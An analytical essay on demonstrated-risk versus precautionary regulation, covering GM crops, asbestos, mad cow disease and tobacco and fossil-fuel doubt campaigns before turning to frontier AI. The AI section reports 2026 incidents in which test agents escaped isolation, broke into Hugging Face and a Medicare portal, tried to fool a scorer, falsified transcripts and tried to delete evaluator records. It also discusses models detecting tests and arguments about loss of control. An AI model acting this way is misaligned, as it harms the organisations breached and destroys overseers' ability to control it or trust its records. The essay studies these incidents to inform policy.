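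John Losey, an entomologist at Cornell, noticed that milkweed, the only food of monarch caterpillars, was common in and around cornfields. In his laboratory he dusted milkweed leaves with Bt corn pollen, matching by eye the amount he had seen in the field, and put five three-day-old caterpillars on each leaf. In May 1999 he reported in *Nature* that 44 percent of them had died within four days, while none of the caterpillars on leaves with ordinary corn pollen had died.

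Losey had demonstrated a hazard, but nobody could calculate the risk without knowing how many wild caterpillars ate the pollen and how much they ate. Laura Jesse and John Obrycki of Iowa State University had come a little closer to calculating it by placing potted milkweed in cornfields, where pollen landed on the plants naturally. They too found that the pollen could kill very young caterpillars.

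The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) wanted action before anyone had measured the risk. EDF's *EPA Asked To Limit Genetically Engineered Corn To Protect Butterflies* called for borders of ordinary corn, 40 to 60 feet wide, around Bt fields. Most corn pollen lands within a few dozen feet of the plant, so the borders would have been a cheap precaution.

EPA did not require them, but in January 2000 it did require farmers to plant at least 20 percent ordinary corn, or 50 percent in cotton-growing areas. Marden describes these limits as partly a response to the monarch study. But EPA's *Bt. Corn Insect Resistance Management Announced for 2000 Growing Season* (2000) presents them as a way to keep pests from becoming resistant to the toxin, and calls the measures to protect monarchs voluntary.

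EPA was firmer about requiring evidence. In December 1999 it ordered the companies to supply data on subjects such as where monarchs lay their eggs and how toxic the pollen was. A company that wanted to keep selling had to provide the data, because EPA had limited the first Bt registrations to five years, which was unusual for a pesticide.

The first round of field research did not settle the argument. Industry had paid for about 60 percent of the studies presented at a meeting in November 1999, and a trade group sent a press release predicting a reassuring conclusion before the scientists had finished talking. The Department of Agriculture and the companies then contributed $100,000 each for new studies. A committee that included Monsanto and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, set the priorities for those studies.

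In September 2001 the researchers published six papers. The average milkweed leaf in a cornfield carried about 150 grains of pollen per square centimetre, and the most heavily coated carried about 1,500. Pollen from Bt11, a common variety, killed no caterpillars at 1,000 grains per square centimetre. Mark Sears of the University of Guelph estimated that fewer than 1 percent of North American monarchs would be exposed to enough pollen to affect their growth even slightly.

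Another variety, Event 176, had about 100 times as much toxin in its pollen as Bt11 and did harm caterpillars. It protected the stalks poorly, so few farmers had bought it, and its maker was already withdrawing it. Karen Oberhauser, an entomologist at the University of Minnesota, argued that EPA had approved a dangerous product and that only luck had kept it from spreading. Her criticism is fair because researchers could have tested the pollen on caterpillars before any farmer planted the corn.

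EPA renewed the other registrations in October 2001 and asked for studies of longer exposure. Galen Dively and colleagues published one such study in 2004. About 24 percent fewer caterpillars reached adulthood when they ate Bt pollen throughout the season, but so few monarchs would be exposed that the researchers estimated the additional deaths at 0.6 percent.

Crops modified to tolerate herbicides may have hurt monarchs more than toxic pollen did, because they let farmers spray fields with the weedkiller glyphosate, which also kills milkweed. John Pleasants and Oberhauser estimated in 2013 that between 1999 and 2010 milkweed in the Midwest had declined by 58 percent and the number of monarchs produced there by 81 percent. In 2016 the National Academies committee did not consider the connection proven, and researchers still disagree about it. If Pleasants and Oberhauser are right, the dispute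 over toxic pollen drew attention to the smaller risk.

European advisers have been more cautious about pollen. In *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, they say the risk from one Bt maize to highly sensitive butterflies and moths is hypothetical, because nobody has identified a species that sensitive. They had still recommended keeping the maize 20 metres from protected habitats, because few species have been tested. The 1992 White House policy would probably not have allowed an agency to require that distance.

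### StarLink

EPA was more cautious about StarLink, another insect-resistant corn. Its protein, Cry9C, could survive cooking and was hard to digest, two properties that some food allergens share. Few proteins that resist digestion are allergens (University of Hawai‘i at Manoa, 2014), so these properties were only a reason for suspicion. The developer, Plant Genetic Systems, thought its tests showed no resemblance to known allergens, but EPA's scientific advisers thought the tests could not rule out an allergy.

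On 12 May 1998, EPA (1998) registered StarLink corn for animal feed, seed production and industrial uses such as ethanol, but not for food. Other corn grown within 660 feet could not be used in food either, in case StarLink had pollinated it. EPA capped planting at 120,000 acres and made the company liable if its customers broke the terms.

The registration also listed ten research and monitoring tasks the company had to complete to remove the expiry date. EPA had kept StarLink out of food because it lacked evidence about allergies, but all ten tasks concerned insects and none would have produced that evidence. The registration did not require anyone to test grain on its way to food mills.

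The next year, EPA (1999) raised the cap to 2.5 million acres, about 20 times the original limit. Farmers planted roughly 350,000 acres in 2000, less than 0.5 percent of the American corn crop. But grain handlers routinely mix corn from many farms after harvest, so this small share could end up in a large amount of food.

In September 2000, the environmental groups' laboratory found StarLink in Kraft taco shells sold under the Taco Bell name. The corn also turned up in other American products and in Japan. Food companies recalled products, and the manufacturer and the federal government bought up the crop, according to CBS News. Aventis, which had acquired StarLink through mergers, gave up the registration. In *Statement by Stephen Johnson EPA Deputy Assistant Administrator for Pesticides Regarding StarLink*, Johnson said that EPA had no evidence of allergic reactions but that Aventis had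 clearly failed to keep the corn out of food.

By then people were reporting that they had fallen ill after eating corn products, and FDA asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to investigate. CDC reviewed reports from 51 people and judged that 28 had symptoms consistent with an allergic reaction, and 17 of those 28 gave blood samples (*Investigation of Human Health Effects Associated with Potential Exposure to Genetically Modified Corn*, 2001).

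FDA tested the blood for IgE antibodies to Cry9C. IgE is the type of antibody behind immediate allergic reactions. For comparison, FDA also tested 21 samples taken before farmers grew StarLink and six from people with many allergies. A sample counted as positive if its reading was more than 2.5 times the average of the pre-StarLink samples. No sample was positive in any run. In the first run, the cut-off was 0.245 and the highest reading from anyone who had reported a reaction was 0.107.

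The test detected known allergies to cats, grass and peanuts. But CDC had no blood from a person known to be allergic to Cry9C, so it could not be sure the test would detect that allergy. In addition, some food allergies produce no detectable IgE. CDC found no evidence that StarLink had caused the reactions, but because of these limits it did not completely rule StarLink out.

The sample was also small. If the test was perfect and StarLink had caused a quarter of the reactions, the chance of finding no case among 17 people would be 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8 percent. If StarLink had caused only 5 percent of the reactions, the chance would be 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 percent. The negative results are therefore good evidence against StarLink as a common cause of the reported reactions, but weak evidence against it as an occasional cause.

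EPA's advisers concluded in December 2000 that Cry9C had a "medium likelihood" of being an allergen but a "low probability" of sensitizing people at the amounts in food. In July 2001 they said that StarLink had still not been proven safe, according to an Associated Press story on GMWatch, *EPA rejects biotech corn as human food*. EPA (2007) found no scientific evidence linking the corn to allergic reactions, but the review *Methods of crop improvement and applications towards fortifying food security* states that StarLink caused them.

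EPA made a cautious decision about StarLink, but containment failed, and nobody has shown that the corn injured anyone. A supporter of the demonstrated-risk rule can reasonably call the episode a false alarm, since a regulator following the rule would have allowed the corn in food and avoided the recalls. Critics can reply that EPA could not have known in 1998 that it was a false alarm, and that the same system would also have failed to keep a dangerous protein out of food. Both sides have reason to want better allergy tests before planting, which CDC also recommended.

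### The cost of regulating modified crops

StarLink corn earned less than $1 million in revenue and could cost Aventis as much as $1 billion, according to *Anti borer corn seed still few bugs*. Most costs of biotechnology regulation are smaller and fall on companies before they sell anything.

The highest estimates come from CropLife International, which represents seed and pesticide companies and wants lighter rules. A survey it commissioned in 2011 put the average cost of developing and registering a new modified trait at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. A 2022 update put the total at $115 million and the regulatory share at about $43 million. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues used companies' records in a 2007 *Nature Biotechnology* article and found that compliance for two common types of modified corn cost about $6 million to $15 million. These figures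 include the cost of foreign approvals, so American agencies are responsible for only part of them.

These costs are heaviest for small crops. A cost of $35 million comes to $3.50 an acre over 10 million acres of corn, but $17,500 an acre over 2,000 acres of a tropical fruit. The cost alone may keep a safe and useful variety of a minor crop from ever reaching farmers, and nobody will count that loss as a false alarm.

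In 2020 the Department of Agriculture tried to reduce the burden by exempting some modified plants that breeders could also have produced conventionally. A federal court in California struck down the rule in December 2024, holding that the department had not adequately justified it. The court did not find that the exempted plants were dangerous. *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies*, from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), calls the rule a common-sense improvement and complains that developers again face slow and costly permits. Congress created the commission, which wants faster approvals so that the United States can compete with China.

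In January 2026 the NSCEB followed up with *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, the first in a series of papers with detailed proposals for medical products, plants, microbes and animals. It contrasts the approval of two products. Virus-resistant papaya, which rescued Hawaii's growers, won full approval about six years after its first application for field trials in 1991. A mosquito engineered to have only male offspring, which do not bite, still lacked American approval 15 years after its developer first applied. Brazil approved the mosquito in nine years, and the commission credits it with a 90 percent reduction in the mosquitoes that spread dengue there.

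The delay over the engineered mosquito plausibly put lives at risk, but the demand for safety evidence caused only part of it. Responsibility passed from the Department of Agriculture to FDA and then to EPA because none of the old statutes clearly covered an engineered insect. The commission blames laws that predate biotechnology. This is stronger evidence against Marden's third tenet, that existing statutes are sufficient, than against precaution.

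The commission also proposes conditional approvals, which would let a developer sell a product for limited uses while gathering more data. StarLink's registration was much like this, with an expiry date, an acreage cap and a ban on food use. Limited approval can be a good compromise if someone checks that buyers follow the limits.

### Asbestos and mad cow disease

Most of the harms people feared from modified crops have so far been minor or absent. The main collection of case studies on hazards that proved real is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency asked experts on 14 hazards to identify when the early warnings came, how officials used them, and the costs and benefits of the response. It published a second volume with more cases in 2013.

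In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned that asbestos dust was harming workers. A 1906 French report described about 50 deaths at one textile factory. In 1930 a British government study found lung scarring in two-thirds of long-serving workers, and Britain introduced dust controls the next year. Richard Doll established the link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1955, and by 1960 doctors in South Africa had linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The European Union did not agree on a full ban until 1999.

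The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The volume cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but still unproven, would have meant about 34,000 fewer victims and €19 billion less in costs.

Much of this delay came after the evidence was available. By 1955 governments had verifiable evidence of both scarring and lung cancer, so a rule of demonstrated risk would have allowed strict controls more than 40 years before the ban. The earlier period is a better example of delay under such a rule, because inspectors had good reason to suspect harm but nobody was required to study the workers.

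Mad cow disease is a better test because the danger to people was unknown. In 1979 a British royal commission warned that feeding animal remains to livestock might spread disease to the animals and then to people. Government vets identified the new cattle disease in November 1986. In July 1988 ministers banned feed containing the remains of cattle and sheep, and in November 1989 they banned the sale of brain, spinal cord and some other offal for human food.

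These controls came before anyone had shown harm to people, so the government did not strictly follow the rule. But it enforced them poorly, and more than 40,000 cattle born after the feed ban developed the disease. The government's scientific advisers had reported in February 1989 that the risk to people appeared remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Ministers stressed the reassurance, and in May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

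In March 1996 the British government announced that a new and fatal human brain disease was probably linked to infected beef. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain. Because it takes years to appear, most of the victims had probably been infected before the first cases were identified. By the time there was proof in people, most of the harm could no longer be prevented. The danger could also have been overestimated, since in 2000 modellers could not rule out as many as 136,000 deaths.

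### How companies used demands for more proof

Officials were slow or reluctant to act on asbestos and mad cow disease. With tobacco, the companies set out to delay them. In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they placed *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research.

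When officials must prove harm before they can regulate, a company can avoid regulation just by keeping the evidence below the standard they require. Tobacco companies paid for research into other causes of cancer and publicized scientists who doubted that smoking caused it. They could also ask for evidence that nobody could ethically produce, such as an experiment that assigned people to smoke for decades. A Brown & Williamson executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

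In the 1990s Philip Morris also tried to raise the evidence threshold. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz use the company's internal documents to describe the campaign in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (2001). After the EPA concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, Philip Morris helped set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. The company also promoted research standards under which regulators would discount a relative risk of 2 or less, meaning that exposed people get a disease at no more than twice the rate of unexposed people.

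The number 2 sounds reasonable because of a simple formula:

share of exposed people's cases due to the exposure = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

At a relative risk of 2, the exposure accounts for half of the cases among exposed people, so an exposed patient's illness is as likely as not to be due to it. Secondhand smoke has a relative risk for lung cancer of about 1.25, so it accounts for 20 percent of such cases. A patient might struggle to win a lawsuit on that figure, but so many people were exposed that EPA attributed about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States to secondhand smoke. If regulators had required a relative risk of 2 before acting, they would have ignored those deaths.

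Fossil-fuel companies used similar methods on climate change. An Exxon scientist warned the company's managers about global warming in 1977. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that the company's projections from 1977 to 2003 predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, close to what happened. Yet in 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, drafted a plan that defined victory partly as average citizens recognizing uncertainties in climate science.

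ExxonMobil replies that critics have selected its documents unfairly and that its scientists published their work openly. They did publish much of it, but few newspaper readers would have seen it. Delay was especially valuable to the companies and harmful to everyone else, because carbon dioxide from burned fuel stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

A rule of regulating only demonstrated risks would have allowed strong controls on cigarettes in the 1950s if officials had decided in advance what evidence counted as a demonstration. Marden complained that nobody had decided this for American biotechnology policy. Without a fixed threshold, a company can call each new study insufficient and ask for another.

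### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution say that such histories leave out all the warnings that came to nothing. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reply in the 2013 volume of *Late lessons*, building on a review that Hansen had published with colleagues in 2007. They had collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms, and accepted only four:

- **Swine flu in 1976.** The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.
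- **Saccharin.** FDA proposed a ban in 1977 after the sweetener caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress required warning labels instead, and dropped them in 2000 after researchers found that the mechanism did not apply to people.
- **Food irradiation.** Regulators restricted the use of radiation to kill germs in food.
- **Southern corn leaf blight.** After a fungus destroyed much of the 1970 American corn crop, officials prepared for a second epidemic that did not arrive.

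Hansen and his colleagues counted a case as a false alarm only if the government had acted and the science had since shown the action to be unnecessary. They excluded alarms that never led to regulation and cases in which scientists still disagreed. Since nobody can prove a product completely harmless, a mistaken control may remain in dispute indefinitely and never be counted. Their result, four out of 88 or 4.5 percent, is therefore not the share of all warnings, or of all regulations, that prove mistaken. The review does show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, because many of the cases on them turned out to be real risks.

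The *Late lessons* cases have the opposite bias. The agency's editors wanted to learn from delay, so they chose mostly hazards that had proved real and asked contributors to look for early warnings. Someone who searches hard enough can find an early warning for almost any disaster. Readers do not learn how many equally worrying reports from factory inspectors in 1898 turned out to be false alarms, so they cannot tell how often acting on such a report would have been right. People who argue about AI regulation now use examples from both kinds of list.

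Successful precautions are hard to count too. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company's safety data were inadequate. She did not know that it caused birth defects. Her caution is famous only because other countries sold the drug and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs. If every country had refused it, people might now cite thalidomide as a useful drug that overcautious regulators blocked.

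A fairer method is to collect the warnings first and check later which were right. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He took 31 health warnings from a collection that another researcher had assembled in the 1970s. The warnings dated from the 1950s and 1960s and covered subjects such as fluoridation, DDT and birth control pills. Mazur judged each one with 30 to 50 years of hindsight, then compared the true warnings with the false ones by who had raised them, how biased their main supporters were and how the press had covered them. His sample is small and includes only warnings that attracted public attention, so it leaves out hazards that nobody noticed in time to warn about.

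## Which risks of frontier AI can be demonstrated

Mazur could judge the warnings he studied because 30 to 50 years had passed. Nobody can do that yet for frontier AI, because most warnings are recent and companies replace their models every few months. But we can already check what kind of evidence supports each warning. Some harms have happened, and outsiders have investigated them. Other dangers have appeared only in tests of what a model can do, or in experiments that compare people working with and without AI. The worst outcomes people fear are still supported only by forecasts and theory.

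### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack into software. It ran the models as agents, which carry out a long series of actions on a computer without a person directing every step. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but they got past both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack it.

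Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff made the connection to the intrusion the next day. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this was about a week after the breach. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant.

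OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

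The agents gained administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's systems, but the known damage was small by comparison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports only that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, though it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer data.

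Investigators know much more about what the agents did than why. OpenAI says a primary cause was that the agents were searching for answers to the test problems. It had given them 898 problems, including 198 that none of its models had solved, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed. METR thinks the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. The scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade, so the attack did not raise any agent's score.

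Both explanations rely partly on the text a model generates while working through a problem, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

OpenAI was running these models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's public safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR did not check that claim. If it is correct, the break-in is good evidence of a risk from testing inside AI companies and weaker evidence of a risk from public chatbots. A regulator who looked only at finished products would have missed the break-in, because a model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage.

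### The Medicare portal and the wider count

An earlier incident took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency running Medicare uses to receive security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

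OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said much the same, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. How reassuring this is depends on how thorough the search was. The portal held non-sensitive statistics, though, so there was probably little personal data to find.

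The delay is more worrying than the damage. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. By 26 September, the company had warned more than 100 organisations around the world about its agents' behaviour, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

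California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Anthropic and Meta have said that their own systems hacked into places they should not have.

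The eighty cases are enough for a regulator to be sure that agents sometimes take unauthorised actions, but not yet to quantify the harm to expect. If the cases came from a billion runs, the rate would be about 1 in 12.5 million. That figure would be misleading, because a single case can involve hundreds of agents and OpenAI is still searching its records. It would also count a harmless visit to a website the same as an attack on a hospital.

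### Simulated attacks and real software flaws

Agents can also do damage because someone tells them to. The main evidence on this misuse comes from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can carry out a specified dangerous task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, had finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version finished it in 6 of 10.

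A single success shows that a model has the ability, but its success rate is much less certain. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about 18 percent of the time. The May result therefore suggests improvement but doesn't prove it.

The simulated network also lacked the security staff and much of the defensive software a real company would have. Like John Losey's monarch experiment, the test therefore demonstrated a hazard but not the size of the risk.

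OpenAI has since published results on real software. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) describes a mid-October test of an unreleased model on Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws and produced 948 working methods for a user with limited access to take full control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per method.

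These are OpenAI's own figures, and an attacker would first need some access to the machine. The same work helps defenders, since OpenAI also used the model to write repairs. This makes counts of disclosed vulnerabilities hard to interpret. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed software vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The increase could mean more danger, or that defenders are finding more flaws before attackers do.

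There is also evidence that people misuse these abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Together with the tests, this is strong evidence that AI can help people carry out cyberattacks and that some already use it to do so. Nobody has produced a good estimate of how much extra damage AI has caused, partly because the same attackers would have attempted some attacks without it.

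### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Many AI researchers also worry that a model could help someone without training make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would be unethical, so researchers give volunteers safer laboratory tasks that need similar skills.

Hong and co-authors published the most direct test in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of biology tasks with help from mid-2025 AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core series, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

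With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is statistically compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about nine percentage points, or raising it by about six, which would nearly double it. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had.

The AI group did, however, do better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

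Written tests had suggested a much greater danger. In April 2025, Götting and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on practical virology questions, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. Models of about the same generation made no clear difference to novices in the laboratory, probably because good written answers do not give anyone steady hands or the judgement to notice that an experiment is failing. High scores on written tests are therefore weak evidence that an AI model makes a biological attack more likely.

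The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent, but it cannot settle whether the same is true of models released a year or more later. For example, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step network attack. A test of mid-2025 models would have recorded no successes, and a reader who relied on that result in April 2026 would have wrongly concluded that no model could finish the attack.

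Hong and co-authors also studied only novices. A trained biologist with a specific problem might benefit more from AI, or might already know everything it could offer. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so regulators have little evidence to show that these models cause harm or to reassure them that the models are safe.

### Loss of control and the intelligence explosion

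California claims that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but the episodes it refers to ended. In a catastrophic loss of control, AI systems would act against people's wishes on a large scale and nobody could stop them.

The usual argument that people could lose control of an AI system has three steps. Training can leave a capable system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and gains more resources, so it will tend to resist shutdown. If it is capable enough, it will succeed.

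The July break-in supports the first part of this argument. The agents pursued high scores in ways OpenAI had not wanted, and OpenAI found that some began collecting credentials and access that might help the whole group rather than their own task.

There is also some evidence of persistence. Fortune (2026) describes research that traced more than 15,000 edits on a German wiki to AI agents, which had used its pages to share advice on cheating and hacking. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. But the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses visited the site. OpenAI also began shutting down the July tests once it understood what was happening.

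No event so far has tested the last step, which is whether a system could keep people from stopping it. No safe experiment could test this fully, because a system permanently escaping human control would be a disaster. A successful shutdown shows only that people could control that system on that occasion. As Taleb and colleagues argued about ruin, past survival is weak evidence of safety when the danger may be growing.

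An intelligence explosion is equally hard to verify. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. This would produce runaway progress only if each improvement came faster than the one before.

Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each later one takes 5 percent less time than the one before. All the generations would then take 12 ÷ 0.05 = 240 months, so in theory an unlimited number would arrive within 20 years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but perhaps not before the systems had become far more capable than people. If each generation took 5 percent longer than the one before, progress would keep slowing down and there would be no intelligence explosion.

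After three generations, the accelerating path has taken 34.2 months and the slowing one 37.8 months. One delayed release could account for the 3.6-month difference. Researchers can measure how fast models have improved so far, and a long run of ever shorter intervals between generations would be evidence for an explosion. But they would still have to assume that the trend continues in systems nobody has built.

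*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, acknowledges that experts disagree about the probability of severe and possibly irreversible harm from AI. Given this deep uncertainty, it would be wrong to call catastrophic loss of control either demonstrated or disproved.

### Why the evidence falls short

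Better evidence would narrow some of this disagreement, but models improve faster than researchers can build tests for them. METR, for example, measures the length of the tasks a model can handle. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To locate that point, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails.

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. Measuring longer time horizons reliably would require more long tasks, which are expensive to add. Having five people each attempt a 100-hour task takes 500 hours of skilled work for a single data point.

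A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass many tests, so a clean result is weaker evidence that the model behaves well in ordinary use.

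The July agents behaved badly even though their reasoning logs discuss at length how the test would score them. They also looked for ways to edit or delete the records that an evaluator would read. Testers can usually believe bad behaviour when they see it, but when they see good behaviour they have to ask whether the model recognised the test and whether the record is complete.

Test results for AI models also go out of date quickly, unlike those for a tomato, whose genes stay much the same from one season to the next. In June, OpenAI reported that a model had found just over 24 working attacks on Linux. In October, it counted 948 attacks of the same kind from a later model. The two efforts probably also differed in scale, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase. But anyone who relied on the June figure would have badly underestimated what was possible four months later.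 If a model can do something dangerous, its successors usually can too, but evidence that it can't may be out of date by the next release.

Most of the relevant data belongs to the developers. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry, and the 2026 incidents support this finding. OpenAI did not discuss the wiki publicly until Reuters had reported on it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Forlini notes that OpenAI's August report also omitted the instructions the company had given the agents.

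METR got unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. METR says that, apart from those it noted, no redactions mattered to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and admit this affected how they wrote and edited theirs, though they stand by the findings.

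A full investigation would need to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

Evaluators' access is improving. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to Information Age, OpenAI also said the week before the Australian hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records for possible incidents.

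This is better than EPA's position on old industrial chemicals, when many companies had never looked for evidence of harm. But OpenAI chose to do the search and picked the evaluators. A company that searched less thoroughly would have fewer incidents to report and would seem safer under a rule of demonstrated risk.

### How strong the evidence is

The ratings below describe how well the evidence establishes each risk, not how much the risk matters. Unauthorised actions and cyber misuse rate highest because investigators have examined real cases. Biological misuse falls in between because models have relevant knowledge, but the only laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. For loss of control and an intelligence explosion, the evidence supports some steps in the argument but not the conclusion.

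| Risk | Main evidence | What nobody has shown | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins in June and July 2026; over 100 organisations warned by September | How often it happens and how much harm to expect | Well documented |
| Cyber misuse | 32-step simulated attack finished in 3 and then 6 of 10 attempts; 948 working attacks on Linux; misuse reported in 2025 | How well models do against active defenders, and how much damage they have added | Well documented |
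| Biological misuse | High scores on written virology tests; 5.2 percent success with AI and 6.6 percent without, using mid-2025 models | Whether current models help novices or experts in the laboratory | Partly documented |
| Intelligence explosion | Theory and trends in how fast models improve | That each improvement will keep coming sooner than the last | Not shown |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Theory, with incidents that support its first steps | That an AI system could keep people from stopping it | Not shown |

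## The argument over evidence-based AI policy

Governments still have to decide what to do about risks that nobody has demonstrated. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California objected in a letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements as examples of a wider demand for "evidence-based" AI policy.

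Hardly anyone in this debate opposes using evidence, but people disagree about whether a government should hold off on regulating when it lacks evidence, and whether it may at least require companies to produce some.

### The case for a high threshold

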